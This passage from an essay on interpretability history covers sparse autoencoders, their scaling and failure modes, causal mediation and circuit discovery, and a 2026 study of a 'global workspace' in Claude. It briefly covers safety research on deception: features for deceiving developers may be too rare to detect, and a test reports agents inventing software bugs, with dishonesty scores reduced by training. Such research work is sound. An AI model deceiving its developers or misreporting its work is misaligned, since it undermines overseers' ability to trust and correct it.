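The Anthropic work is harder to classify. Its researchers had been pursuing all three strategies from the toy-model paper, and Bricken was the first on the team to argue for SAEs. His earlier paper shows that he was interested in sparse codes before Conjecture's report, but he had also read that report and reproduced part of it. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while their own team was treating them as one option among several. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning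 to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's team writes that both groups followed Conjecture's lead, but adds that he doesn't know how directly it inspired Anthropic. He also believes that each group was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work.

On this evidence there were two partly connected discoveries, not three. A more independent discovery may have come from outside interpretability. Conjecture cites 2022 work by James Whittington and colleagues on disentangled representations, which aim to separate the factors behind a set of data. They had shown that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity. Their result covers the mathematical part of Conjecture's finding, but they weren't trying to explain polysemantic neurons.

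### What multiple discovery can show

Sociologists have long used simultaneous discoveries to study how much individuals matter. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients for an invention and enough able people, somebody will probably make it.

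Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions would have been multiple discoveries too if other researchers had not stopped work when they saw the result published. He still thought genius mattered, because a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many lesser scientists. On this account, rare talent mostly affects when a discovery happens.

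Sharkey's own estimate fits this well. He thinks the interim report probably sped up research on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months. If he is right, others would have reached SAEs by the spring of 2023 without him. This is a guess, and he has a stake in the answer, but that stake gave him a reason to guess higher.

The step still required some judgement, because it was not obvious which of the three strategies would work. Conjecture's team worried that SAEs for the largest models might cost more than training the models, and concluded that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive".

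Anthropic spent considerable time on that alternative and gave it up. Brian Chen trained networks in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, which prevents superposition, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common and that each predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both features, even without superposition.

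The Anthropic team also had a theoretical reason to choose SAEs over more powerful algorithms. Exact compressed sensing is computationally very hard, so the model can't be doing it. A more powerful algorithm might therefore recover features that the model can't use. An SAE resembles a layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities. This argument is a conceptual advance, though a smaller one than the idea of superposition.

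An automated search could have done part of the rest. On artificial data, where similarity to the true features gives a score, a program could have compared an SAE with a dozen older algorithms and found the SAE good enough. On a real model, Bricken and colleagues found no comparable score that satisfied them. They tried measuring the total information in the SAE and its output, but this generally didn't track how interpretable the features seemed, so they used a mixture of signals, including reading the features. The paper has 24 authors, and according to its statement of contributions, Bricken and Adly Templeton put a great deal of work into adjusting algorithms and settings. More labour would have helped here in a way it wouldn't have with the toy models.

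Simultaneous discovery therefore weakens the appeal to rare taste, but only for the step from superposition to SAEs. Defenders of the appeal can reply that every team started from the same earlier concept, as is common in multiple discoveries. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population before they arrived at natural selection. A shared source doesn't make the final step any harder, but the ease of that step is little evidence of how hard the source was to produce. Here the source was unusually close to the result, because Elhage and colleagues had already suggested trying dictionary learning. Two groups that follow a published suggestion within a year are weaker evidence of inevitability than two that think of the idea unprompted.

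### Why the 2021 work did not start the field

Yun and colleagues' paper offers a way to test that reply. They had the method, a language model and readable features 18 months before the toy models appeared, but did not use the superposition hypothesis. If the method and tools were enough, their paper should have started the wave of research that came in 2023.

A lack of computing power doesn't explain the 2021 paper's smaller effect, because the work needed little. Nor does obscurity, since Olshausen and Yann LeCun, then one of the best-known people in AI, were both authors. The size of the dictionary is a possible weakness. Bricken and colleagues describe it as having fewer entries than dimensions, although the 2021 paper says dictionaries of this kind are "typically" larger. But Cunningham and colleagues later found that dictionaries smaller than the space of activations had features about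 as interpretable as those of larger ones, though they captured less of the activations. This also means that readable features are not in themselves evidence of superposition.

A bigger difference is what the researchers thought they had found. Yun and colleagues presented dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement probing, which trains a small classifier to read a chosen property from a network's activations. They observed that the individual coordinates of BERT's activations had no clear meaning, and took this as a reason to study something else. To test a dictionary entry, they changed the text and measured the entry's strength. For example, the strength of an entry for runs of adjectives fell only from 9.5 to 9.2 when they substituted other adjectives, but fell to zero in an unrelated sentence. They didn't change the entries and observe the model's output, which would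 test whether the model computes with them.

The superposition hypothesis gave people a reason to care about that question. If features are the real units of a network, a complete dictionary would list everything the network can represent. Cunningham and colleagues describe the hope that such a list could one day guarantee that a model will not behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people, which would be a much greater benefit than a better way to visualise BERT.

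Labelling features had also become easier. Yun's team had to read its examples by hand, but by mid-2023 GPT-4 could label thousands of features. That helps explain how Cunningham's team could compare so many dictionaries, but it can't explain the method's revival, because Conjecture had published its report before GPT-4 came out and had given superposition as its reason for using the method. This order of events suggests that what researchers lacked in 2021 was a reason to use it.

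The change of audience is harder to rule out. The 2021 paper was written for specialists in language processing, while the later work came from people who already wanted to reverse-engineer networks for safety reasons. These researchers might have taken up dictionary learning sooner if someone had shown them the 2021 results. The evidence can't separate this explanation from the conceptual one, because the toy-model paper both supplied the theory and reached that audience.

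## From 512 neurons to millions of features: what engineering and scale added

The language model in which Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic feature had a single layer of 512 neurons, far too few for practical use. When Anthropic announced the result in October 2023, it said the next challenge was to scale the method up to frontier models, and that the main obstacle was now "engineering rather than science". Chris Olah said that same month that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem.

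Later events can test this prediction. If it was right, progress after 2023 depended more on labour and computing power than on ideas, and AI systems that write good code could have done much of the work.

### Moving a hundred terabytes

The toy models of superposition took little engineering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a post written to recruit engineers, describes work that took much more.

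An SAE's training examples must be shuffled, or it learns patterns that come only from their order. At first the activations fit on one graphics processor, and shuffling them was trivial. By the time of the one-layer study, the team had 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. As a stopgap, it divided the output among many jobs, each reading the whole dataset and writing out its own share. This took hours at first and later days.

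In the method that replaced it, each job reads part of the data, shuffles it and distributes it over, for example, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up one hundredth of the final dataset, the second files another hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but it is 100 times smaller than the full dataset. If one machine can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. The team adapted the idea from a public blog post and describes the problem as neither novel nor cutting-edge.

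Labelling a feature requires examples of text that activate it. The team searches 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) to find such examples for millions of features. It splits both the text and the features among many jobs. Each job keeps the strongest examples and a random sample for its own features, and the team then merges the results.

Large dictionaries also don't fit on a single chip. Anthropic has not published the size of its models, but suppose the activations at one point in a model consist of 10,000 numbers. A dictionary with 34 million entries then needs 340 billion weights for the encoder and as many for the decoder. Engineers can split the dictionary across chips. Each chip computes the strengths of its own features and their contribution to the reconstruction, and the chips then add up these contributions to find the error.

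### What the larger dictionaries contained

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published less than eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

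The team used scaling laws to choose the settings. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of the two and found that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute falls roughly as a power law: each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor. As compute increased, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The best learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, fell regularly enough that the team could extrapolate it to the largest runs.

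Many of the resulting features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero. When the team raised this feature's strength, the model reported an error in correct code. When they forced it far below zero on code with a real error, the model predicted the output that the correct code would have produced.

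The team chose these examples because they were clear. In a broader comparison, automatic labels predicted the activity of 100 random features significantly better than that of 100 random neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Besides adding features to the list from the one-layer model, scaling up showed that the method could work on a large model, which was still an open question in 2023.

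Templeton and colleagues also suggest that dictionary learning can protect researchers from their own assumptions. In the Othello case, they point out, it would not have started by assuming that the model represents the board as black and white pieces. If they are right, a tool can do part of what looked like conceptual work.

In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary with 512 entries and found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries they found three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule until the team decoded the strings and found readable text. Nobody had expected the model to make this distinction. The dictionary isolated the feature, but someone still had to work out what it represented. A current AI agent could probably do that too, since it only has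 to explain one feature and can test each guess on new strings.

### Dead features and shrinkage

Many entries in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never activate. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, 35% in the middle one, and 65% in the largest. An eightfold increase from 4 to 34 million entries therefore raised live features only from about 2.7 million to 12 million. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead entries by periodically resetting them to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

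In June 2024, about two weeks after the Anthropic paper, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They report that up to 90% of the entries in a large dictionary can die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a term to the loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic had obtained from a dictionary twice the size.

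The other well-known defect is shrinkage: the sparsity penalty makes active features too weak, by λ/2 each in the earlier example. Templeton and colleagues believed that this significantly harmed their SAEs. Researchers published three repairs in 2024:

- Gated SAEs, from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength. The penalty applies only to the first.
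- TopK SAEs, which Gao's team adapted from a 2013 method, keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs, also from Rajamanoharan's team, leave a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise set it to zero. The penalty depends on how many features are active and ignores their strengths.

Suppose that three features have directions at right angles and that their ideal strengths on some token are 3, 1 and 0.4.

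| Variant | Setting | Strengths | Defect it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | |
| Gated | Threshold 0.5 | 3, 1, 0 | Shrinkage |
| TopK | k = 2 | 3, 1, 0 | Shrinkage, and the need to find the right λ by trial |
| JumpReLU | Threshold 0.5 | 3, 1, 0 | Shrinkage, with a simpler encoder than the gated version |

The better designs still lost a lot of information. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from the largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Performance improves slowly as compute grows, so this doesn't mean the model lost nine tenths of its ability. But successive generations of language models often differ about tenfold in compute, so the lost information may include much of what makes a frontier model different from its predecessor.

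### Which steps had a score

A program could score much of the work described so far, so an AI agent could improve it by trial and error.

| Step | Possible score | What people had to recognise first |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling activations | Time taken, and a check that the order is random | Nothing new |
| Splitting the dictionary across chips | Speed, and agreement with a small run on one chip | Nothing new |
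| Choosing dictionary size, steps and learning rate | Training loss | That a low loss usually goes with readable features |
| Reviving dead features | Share of inactive entries | That inactive entries waste capacity |
| Removing shrinkage | Reconstruction error for a given number of active features | That the penalty, and not a lack of training, lowers the strengths |

The problem behind the last step was easy to diagnose, since statisticians had known about this side effect of the penalty for decades. Once researchers had identified the cause, they found three solutions within a few months. An agent could probably have found at least one of them, and today's agents could do most of the other work in the table. Two companies also reached millions of features within weeks of each other, which suggests that this stage followed from the state of the field.

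Training loss is less secure as a score. Templeton and colleagues write that they have no "ground truth" objective, because reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability. They don't know how to balance the two or how to recognise a good balance. In one attempt to fix shrinkage, they replaced the penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values. The standard metrics improved, so an agent following them would have kept the change, but the features became less interpretable, and the team could not explain why.

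An agent today could add automatic labelling scores to its metrics, and might then reject the tanh penalty. But random networks can also score well, so the scores don't show whether a dictionary describes what the model has learned.

Engineers and researchers also influenced each other's decisions. Anthropic says that it didn't know at first whether SAEs would work, and that it spent more on infrastructure as experiments raised its confidence. It takes judgement to decide when an uncertain method justifies moving a hundred terabytes of data, even if the move itself is routine.

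### Features too rare to find

In July 2024, nine months after his prediction, Olah described five further hurdles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He still considered the progress on superposition very significant and thought researchers could work on the new problems in parallel. But he warned that most of a model's features might be "dark matter", too rare for dictionary learning to detect.

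Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary, probably because the others appear too rarely in the training text. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept if its frequency in that text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, an even chance would require about a billion live features.

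The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its dictionary. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, a dictionary with 100 times as many features also needs about 100 times as much data. Compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of 10,000. Olah estimates that at least 100 times more features remain to be found, based on the San Francisco cafés and street corners that Claude can discuss. Templeton and colleagues expect that extracting all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

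When a feature is missing, other features may still capture its information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Olah also considers the rarest features less important, because they seldom matter. This is only partly reassuring for safety, since a model might rarely use the features involved in deceiving its developers.

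Some ideas for training dictionaries with less compute, such as using only a small part of the dictionary on each token, are ordinary engineering. But Olah thought the rarest features might remain out of reach "barring significant breakthroughs".

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Other problems concern the features that SAEs do find. One San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that a model has an ideal set of very specific features, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones represent individually. On this view, splitting is harmless, and researchers can choose the level of detail they need.

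Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of features. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions a first one had learned, and it broke many of them down further. A feature for Einstein became a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If that is typical, a larger dictionary may contain combinations of simpler features, so its entries need not be the model's basic units.

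Absorption is harder to dismiss. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter, a task where they could check every answer. They found features that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on some of those words, such as "short".

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. If the SAE uses one entry for each, the penalty is 2λ. But if the entry for "short" points halfway between the two directions, that entry alone can reproduce the same activations exactly with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours this solution, so the general "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", though it still looks readable on its other examples. More data or compute would not help, because this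 solution has the lower loss.

Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, and changed only the random starting point. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, which reconstruct activations better, were less consistent across runs than the original design. The agreement that Bricken and colleagues had found between two small models didn't hold in this larger case, although the two studies measured similarity differently.

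Researchers have made progress on some of these defects. Matryoshka SAEs (2025) require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which discourages general features from failing to activate on cases that specific features cover. SAEBench, a 2025 set of eight tests for SAEs, found that Matryoshka SAEs score slightly worse than other designs on the usual reconstruction metrics but do much better at keeping concepts separate. An agent relying on the standard metrics would have rejected this useful change, the opposite of the mistake it would have made with the tanh penalty. Once Chanin's team had described and measured absorption, others could work on it with ordinary methods.

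In 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues still lists dead features, duplication, absorption, splitting and instability between runs as failure modes of SAEs.

### Tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were useful despite these defects, and published negative results in March 2025. The team used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. It compared the SAEs mainly with a linear probe, which learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples.

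The probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features could not even fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but were clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

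That result came from one task, but Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared probes on 113 datasets, including some with few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled examples. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests use the wrong task. Training a probe requires naming a concept and collecting examples of it, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Templeton and colleagues had earlier reported some evidence for it. When they built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to identify a feature, they could not interpret the directions and usually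 could not steer the model with them. They caution that probes might do better with more data.

The reply is convincing as an account of what SAEs are good for, since a tool that suggests hypotheses can be useful even if it misses some concepts. But it gives up much of the original hope of guarantees about a model's behaviour, which were meant to rest on a complete inventory of the model's concepts.

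Olah's prediction was therefore right about the next eight months but too optimistic about what came after. Scale and engineering let researchers extract millions of features and reduce the number of dead ones. They didn't solve absorption or the disagreement between runs, which arise from the SAE training objective. The work on absorption suggests that better objectives may fix these faults while keeping features as the basic unit. The disagreement between runs is a more serious problem for using features this way, because researchers can't choose the best of several dictionaries until they can say what would make one correct.

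## Causal inference and the global workspace: frameworks borrowed from other sciences

Interpretability researchers borrowed sparse coding from neuroscience to find features, but a list of features doesn't show which ones cause a given output. To determine that, researchers borrowed definitions from statistics. In 2026, a team at Anthropic borrowed a theory of consciousness to study which of its representations a model can report and reason with.

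When researchers borrow a framework from another field, people in that field have already done much of the conceptual work. If interpretability can advance by matching known ideas to new problems, language models should be good at it, because they are trained on text from nearly every field.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug treats a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take more aspirin, which also affects the disease. A doctor may want to know how much of the benefit comes from the drug itself. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave general definitions for such questions, building on similar definitions that James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed in 1992.

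Write M(1) for the aspirin a patient takes when given the drug and M(0) for the amount without it. Y(x, m) is the patient's health with treatment x and an amount m of aspirin. Then, averaged over patients:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Suppose average health is 50 with neither the drug nor the extra aspirin, 60 with only the drug, 53 with only the extra aspirin and 70 with both. The total effect is then 20, the direct effect 10 and the indirect effect 3. The remaining 7 arises because the drug and the aspirin reinforce each other.

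In medicine, nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)). Once a patient takes the drug and gets the headaches, we can't know how much aspirin the same patient would have taken without the drug. Pearl therefore worked out the assumptions under which researchers can estimate Y(1, M(0)) from other data.

Researchers studying language models had a related problem. Barez and colleagues describe a period from 2016 to 2019 when probing produced a rich catalogue of the information in models' activations, but a model can contain information without using it.

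Jesse Vig and colleagues, including the statistician Daniel Nevo, addressed this in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Changing "nurse" to "man" corresponded to the drug, and a component of the network to the aspirin. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they recorded its value on the "man" prompt, then ran the "nurse" prompt with the neuron fixed at that value. A small share of the components carried most of the effect.

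### What had to change for networks

In a neural network, researchers need only one more run to measure Y(1, M(0)), the output when the input is 1 but the mediator has the value it would take if the input were 0. They can set any internal value exactly, hold the rest of the input fixed and repeat the experiment as often as they like. They therefore don't need most of the assumptions that statisticians worry about in medicine.

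Neural networks present other difficulties instead. Aspirin is an obvious candidate for a mediator, but a network has many thousands of neurons, and the right unit of analysis isn't obvious. Copying a value from another run can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters, but doesn't show what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They drew on existing theory about when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one.

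For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the state of those neurons, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the neurons store x + y, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If they store only x, it should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they already store the full sum, it should be 15. The hypothesis passes the test if the network gives the predicted answer for many such pairs of inputs.

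Geiger's team applied this to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT matched parts of the proposed algorithm, while a simpler model did not.

The result of a causal abstraction test depends on how freely researchers may choose where a variable is stored. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may read variables from activations in arbitrarily complicated ways, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Even language models with random weights passed the test. Causal abstraction therefore needs a prior assumption about how networks represent things, for instance as linear directions, and statistics could not supply one.

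### One prompt pair

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another. Michael Hanna and colleagues (2023) used a version of it to study how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model correctly favours endings above 32. For comparison, they replaced 1732 with 1701, which makes nearly any ending possible.

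A suitable score is the probability of endings above 32 minus the probability of all others. Suppose it is 0.8 for the 1732 sentence and −0.4 for the 1701 sentence. The experimenter reruns the 1732 sentence but replaces the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its output from the 1701 run. If the score falls to 0.5, that head accounts for 0.3 of the 1.2 difference between the two sentences, or a quarter.

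Hanna's team concluded from many such tests that certain heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and that later layers then raise the probability of larger numbers.

Patching can also mislead. If two heads carry the year and either is enough, replacing only one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Patching in the opposite direction, from the 1732 run into the 1701 run, can reveal them, because each is enough by itself.

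Several groups adopted this operation between 2020 and 2022 under different names, including "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing". As with sparse autoencoders, this suggests that many people could have taken the step once there were language models worth studying. Vig's team used the 19-year-old definitions only a year after GPT-2 appeared.

### Handing the search to a program

By 2023, researchers were patching one component after another to find circuits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Arthur Conmy and colleagues divided this work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with example prompts and a score. They then choose the circuit's units, such as attention heads. Finally, they patch until they find the connections that matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

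ACDC treats the model as a graph in which an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. Working backwards from the output, it tests each edge by sending the value from the comparison prompt along it. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the reduced graph's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes it.

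On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's result included all five component types in their circuit.

The search makes errors because it is greedy and never reconsiders a deletion. If two heads both carry the year, deleting the first edge leaves the score unchanged, but the second then becomes essential and stays. The circuit therefore contains only one of the heads, and the order of the search determines which. The results also vary with τ and the choice of score. Conmy's team reports that ACDC can miss whole classes of component, such as heads that work against the correct answer.

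Checking a program's results against circuits that people found is an imperfect test, because people may have missed something the program finds. A program also can't determine from a list of 68 edges that some carry a year and others compare it, so Hanna's team had to work that out.

This is a clear case of a human framework followed by mechanised labour, and the labour didn't even require an AI system. ACDC is a loop with a stopping rule. Within months, other researchers replaced many of its runs with a faster approximation based on gradients. The approximation still relied on people to choose the behaviour, prompts and units. (Attribution graphs later changed the units from heads to features.)

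### A theory of consciousness applied to Claude

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work mostly in parallel and without awareness. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory of particular brain circuits.

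In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has anything like a global workspace. In people, being able to report a thought is the usual sign that it is conscious, so the researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They made no claim about subjective experience.

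Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from h, the activations at some layer and position in the text. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in the last layer changes when one slightly changes each number in h. This depends on the text, so they averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for all t′ ≥ t

The model uses a matrix, W, to turn its final activations into words. Multiplying W by J gives one direction per vocabulary entry. The scores W J h rank words by how much the activations h generally raise the model's chance of producing them, now or later. Averaging filters out effects that occur only in one context.

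As in dictionary learning, there are more directions than dimensions, so a description of an activation means little unless it uses only a few directions. Gurnee's team therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations that combine a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most a tenth of their variance.

Most of the tests involved swapping one word's direction for another's inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

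| Property in the theory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Reasoning | Ask for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; similar swaps work on 70% of 50 prompts |
| Broadcast | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The expected answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
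| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | It calls the language French but continues the passage in Spanish |
| Limited capacity | Read a list of unrelated words | About six are present at a time, and one or two in any single layer |

The selectivity result is the most informative. Both tasks require information about the language, but only answering the explicit question depends on the J-space. The team also split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of its variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%. The broadcast result is weaker, since most of the ordinary swaps failed. Swaps of number words failed especially often, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers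 in some other form.

### What the theory predicted

The J-lens doesn't depend on neuroscience. It refines the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final word table directly to earlier layers. Its averaged Jacobians resemble ones that other researchers had used to study factual relations. Gurnee and colleagues also note that others had already used the logit lens to find and change intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Global workspace theory deserves credit only if it led to experiments that these earlier results would not have suggested.

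The best evidence comes from the exchange with Dehaene and Naccache in May and June 2026, while Anthropic was still revising its paper. They objected that the draft did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace, and proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths. The paper now includes an experiment of this kind, which mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. The activations followed the mixture smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to have meaningful content, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

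This risky prediction proved correct, but researchers could also have made it without the theory. Gurnee's team cites earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who had found sharp boundaries in the middle layers when they varied the input gradually. The new finding is that the switch begins at about the same depth as the workspace.

Two other experiments are harder to trace to anything except research on consciousness:

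- In animals and people, learning to link two signals separated by a gap seems to require awareness, whereas linking overlapping signals does not. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic translated this into word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space content hurt the model's prediction when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.
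- Psychologists also test control by asking people to avoid an obvious answer. The team gave Claude a passage that implied France and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers left naming almost intact, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often.

Gurnee's team also derived a training method from the idea that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If it does, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked to pause during a task, then tested it without asking for any. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 related word directions raised it back to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed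 at 0.25. On a second test, removal reversed only part of the improvement. Many theories could explain why training on ethical text improved behaviour, so the reversal is better evidence for the workspace account than the improvement is.

### Where the analogy may fail

Anthropic also invited a commentary from Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength. They consider the evidence strong for the first, that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They see signs of the second, but no proof, that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms. The third is the full global workspace theory, which also requires specialised modules and a broadcast that reaches all of them. *Verbalizable Representations*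 doesn't show either.

They also raise a circularity problem. The J-lens selects directions that have large average effects on later output, so one would expect these directions to influence many parts of the network, even if each did so by a separate mechanism. Broad influence is therefore weaker evidence for a workspace than it first seems. The objection is weaker against the selectivity result, because a direction with generally large effects should also have changed the language in which the model continued the passage.

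The comparison of capacity is also loose. People hold about three or four items in working memory. The figure for Claude is about 25 counting active word directions, six counting unrelated list words across layers, and one or two counting those words within a layer. With three ways of counting, at least one was likely to give a result similar to the human figure.

The measurements seem better supported than their interpretation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the same set of commentaries, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. Neither Anthropic nor the theory's inventors are neutral about whether the analogy holds, and both helped design the tests.

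### Could an AI have made the match?

Vig's team had to combine causal statistics with neural networks, and a language model's training covers both. The workspace analogy was even easier to find, because a widely cited 2023 survey led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long had already applied theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, to AI systems. The analogy was also quick to test, as Lindsey's word-sequence experiment went from a suggestion to preliminary results within weeks. An automated researcher could therefore try many analogies and keep those whose predictions succeed.

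The wrong choice of score could still make such a search fail. Researchers often judge lenses by how well they predict the model's next word from an early layer. The J-lens did worst on this measure among the three lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared, so an agent optimising for it would have discarded the J-lens. The J-lens did best on a different test, which measures whether a lens reveals an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To choose that test, the team had to know to look for intermediate steps.

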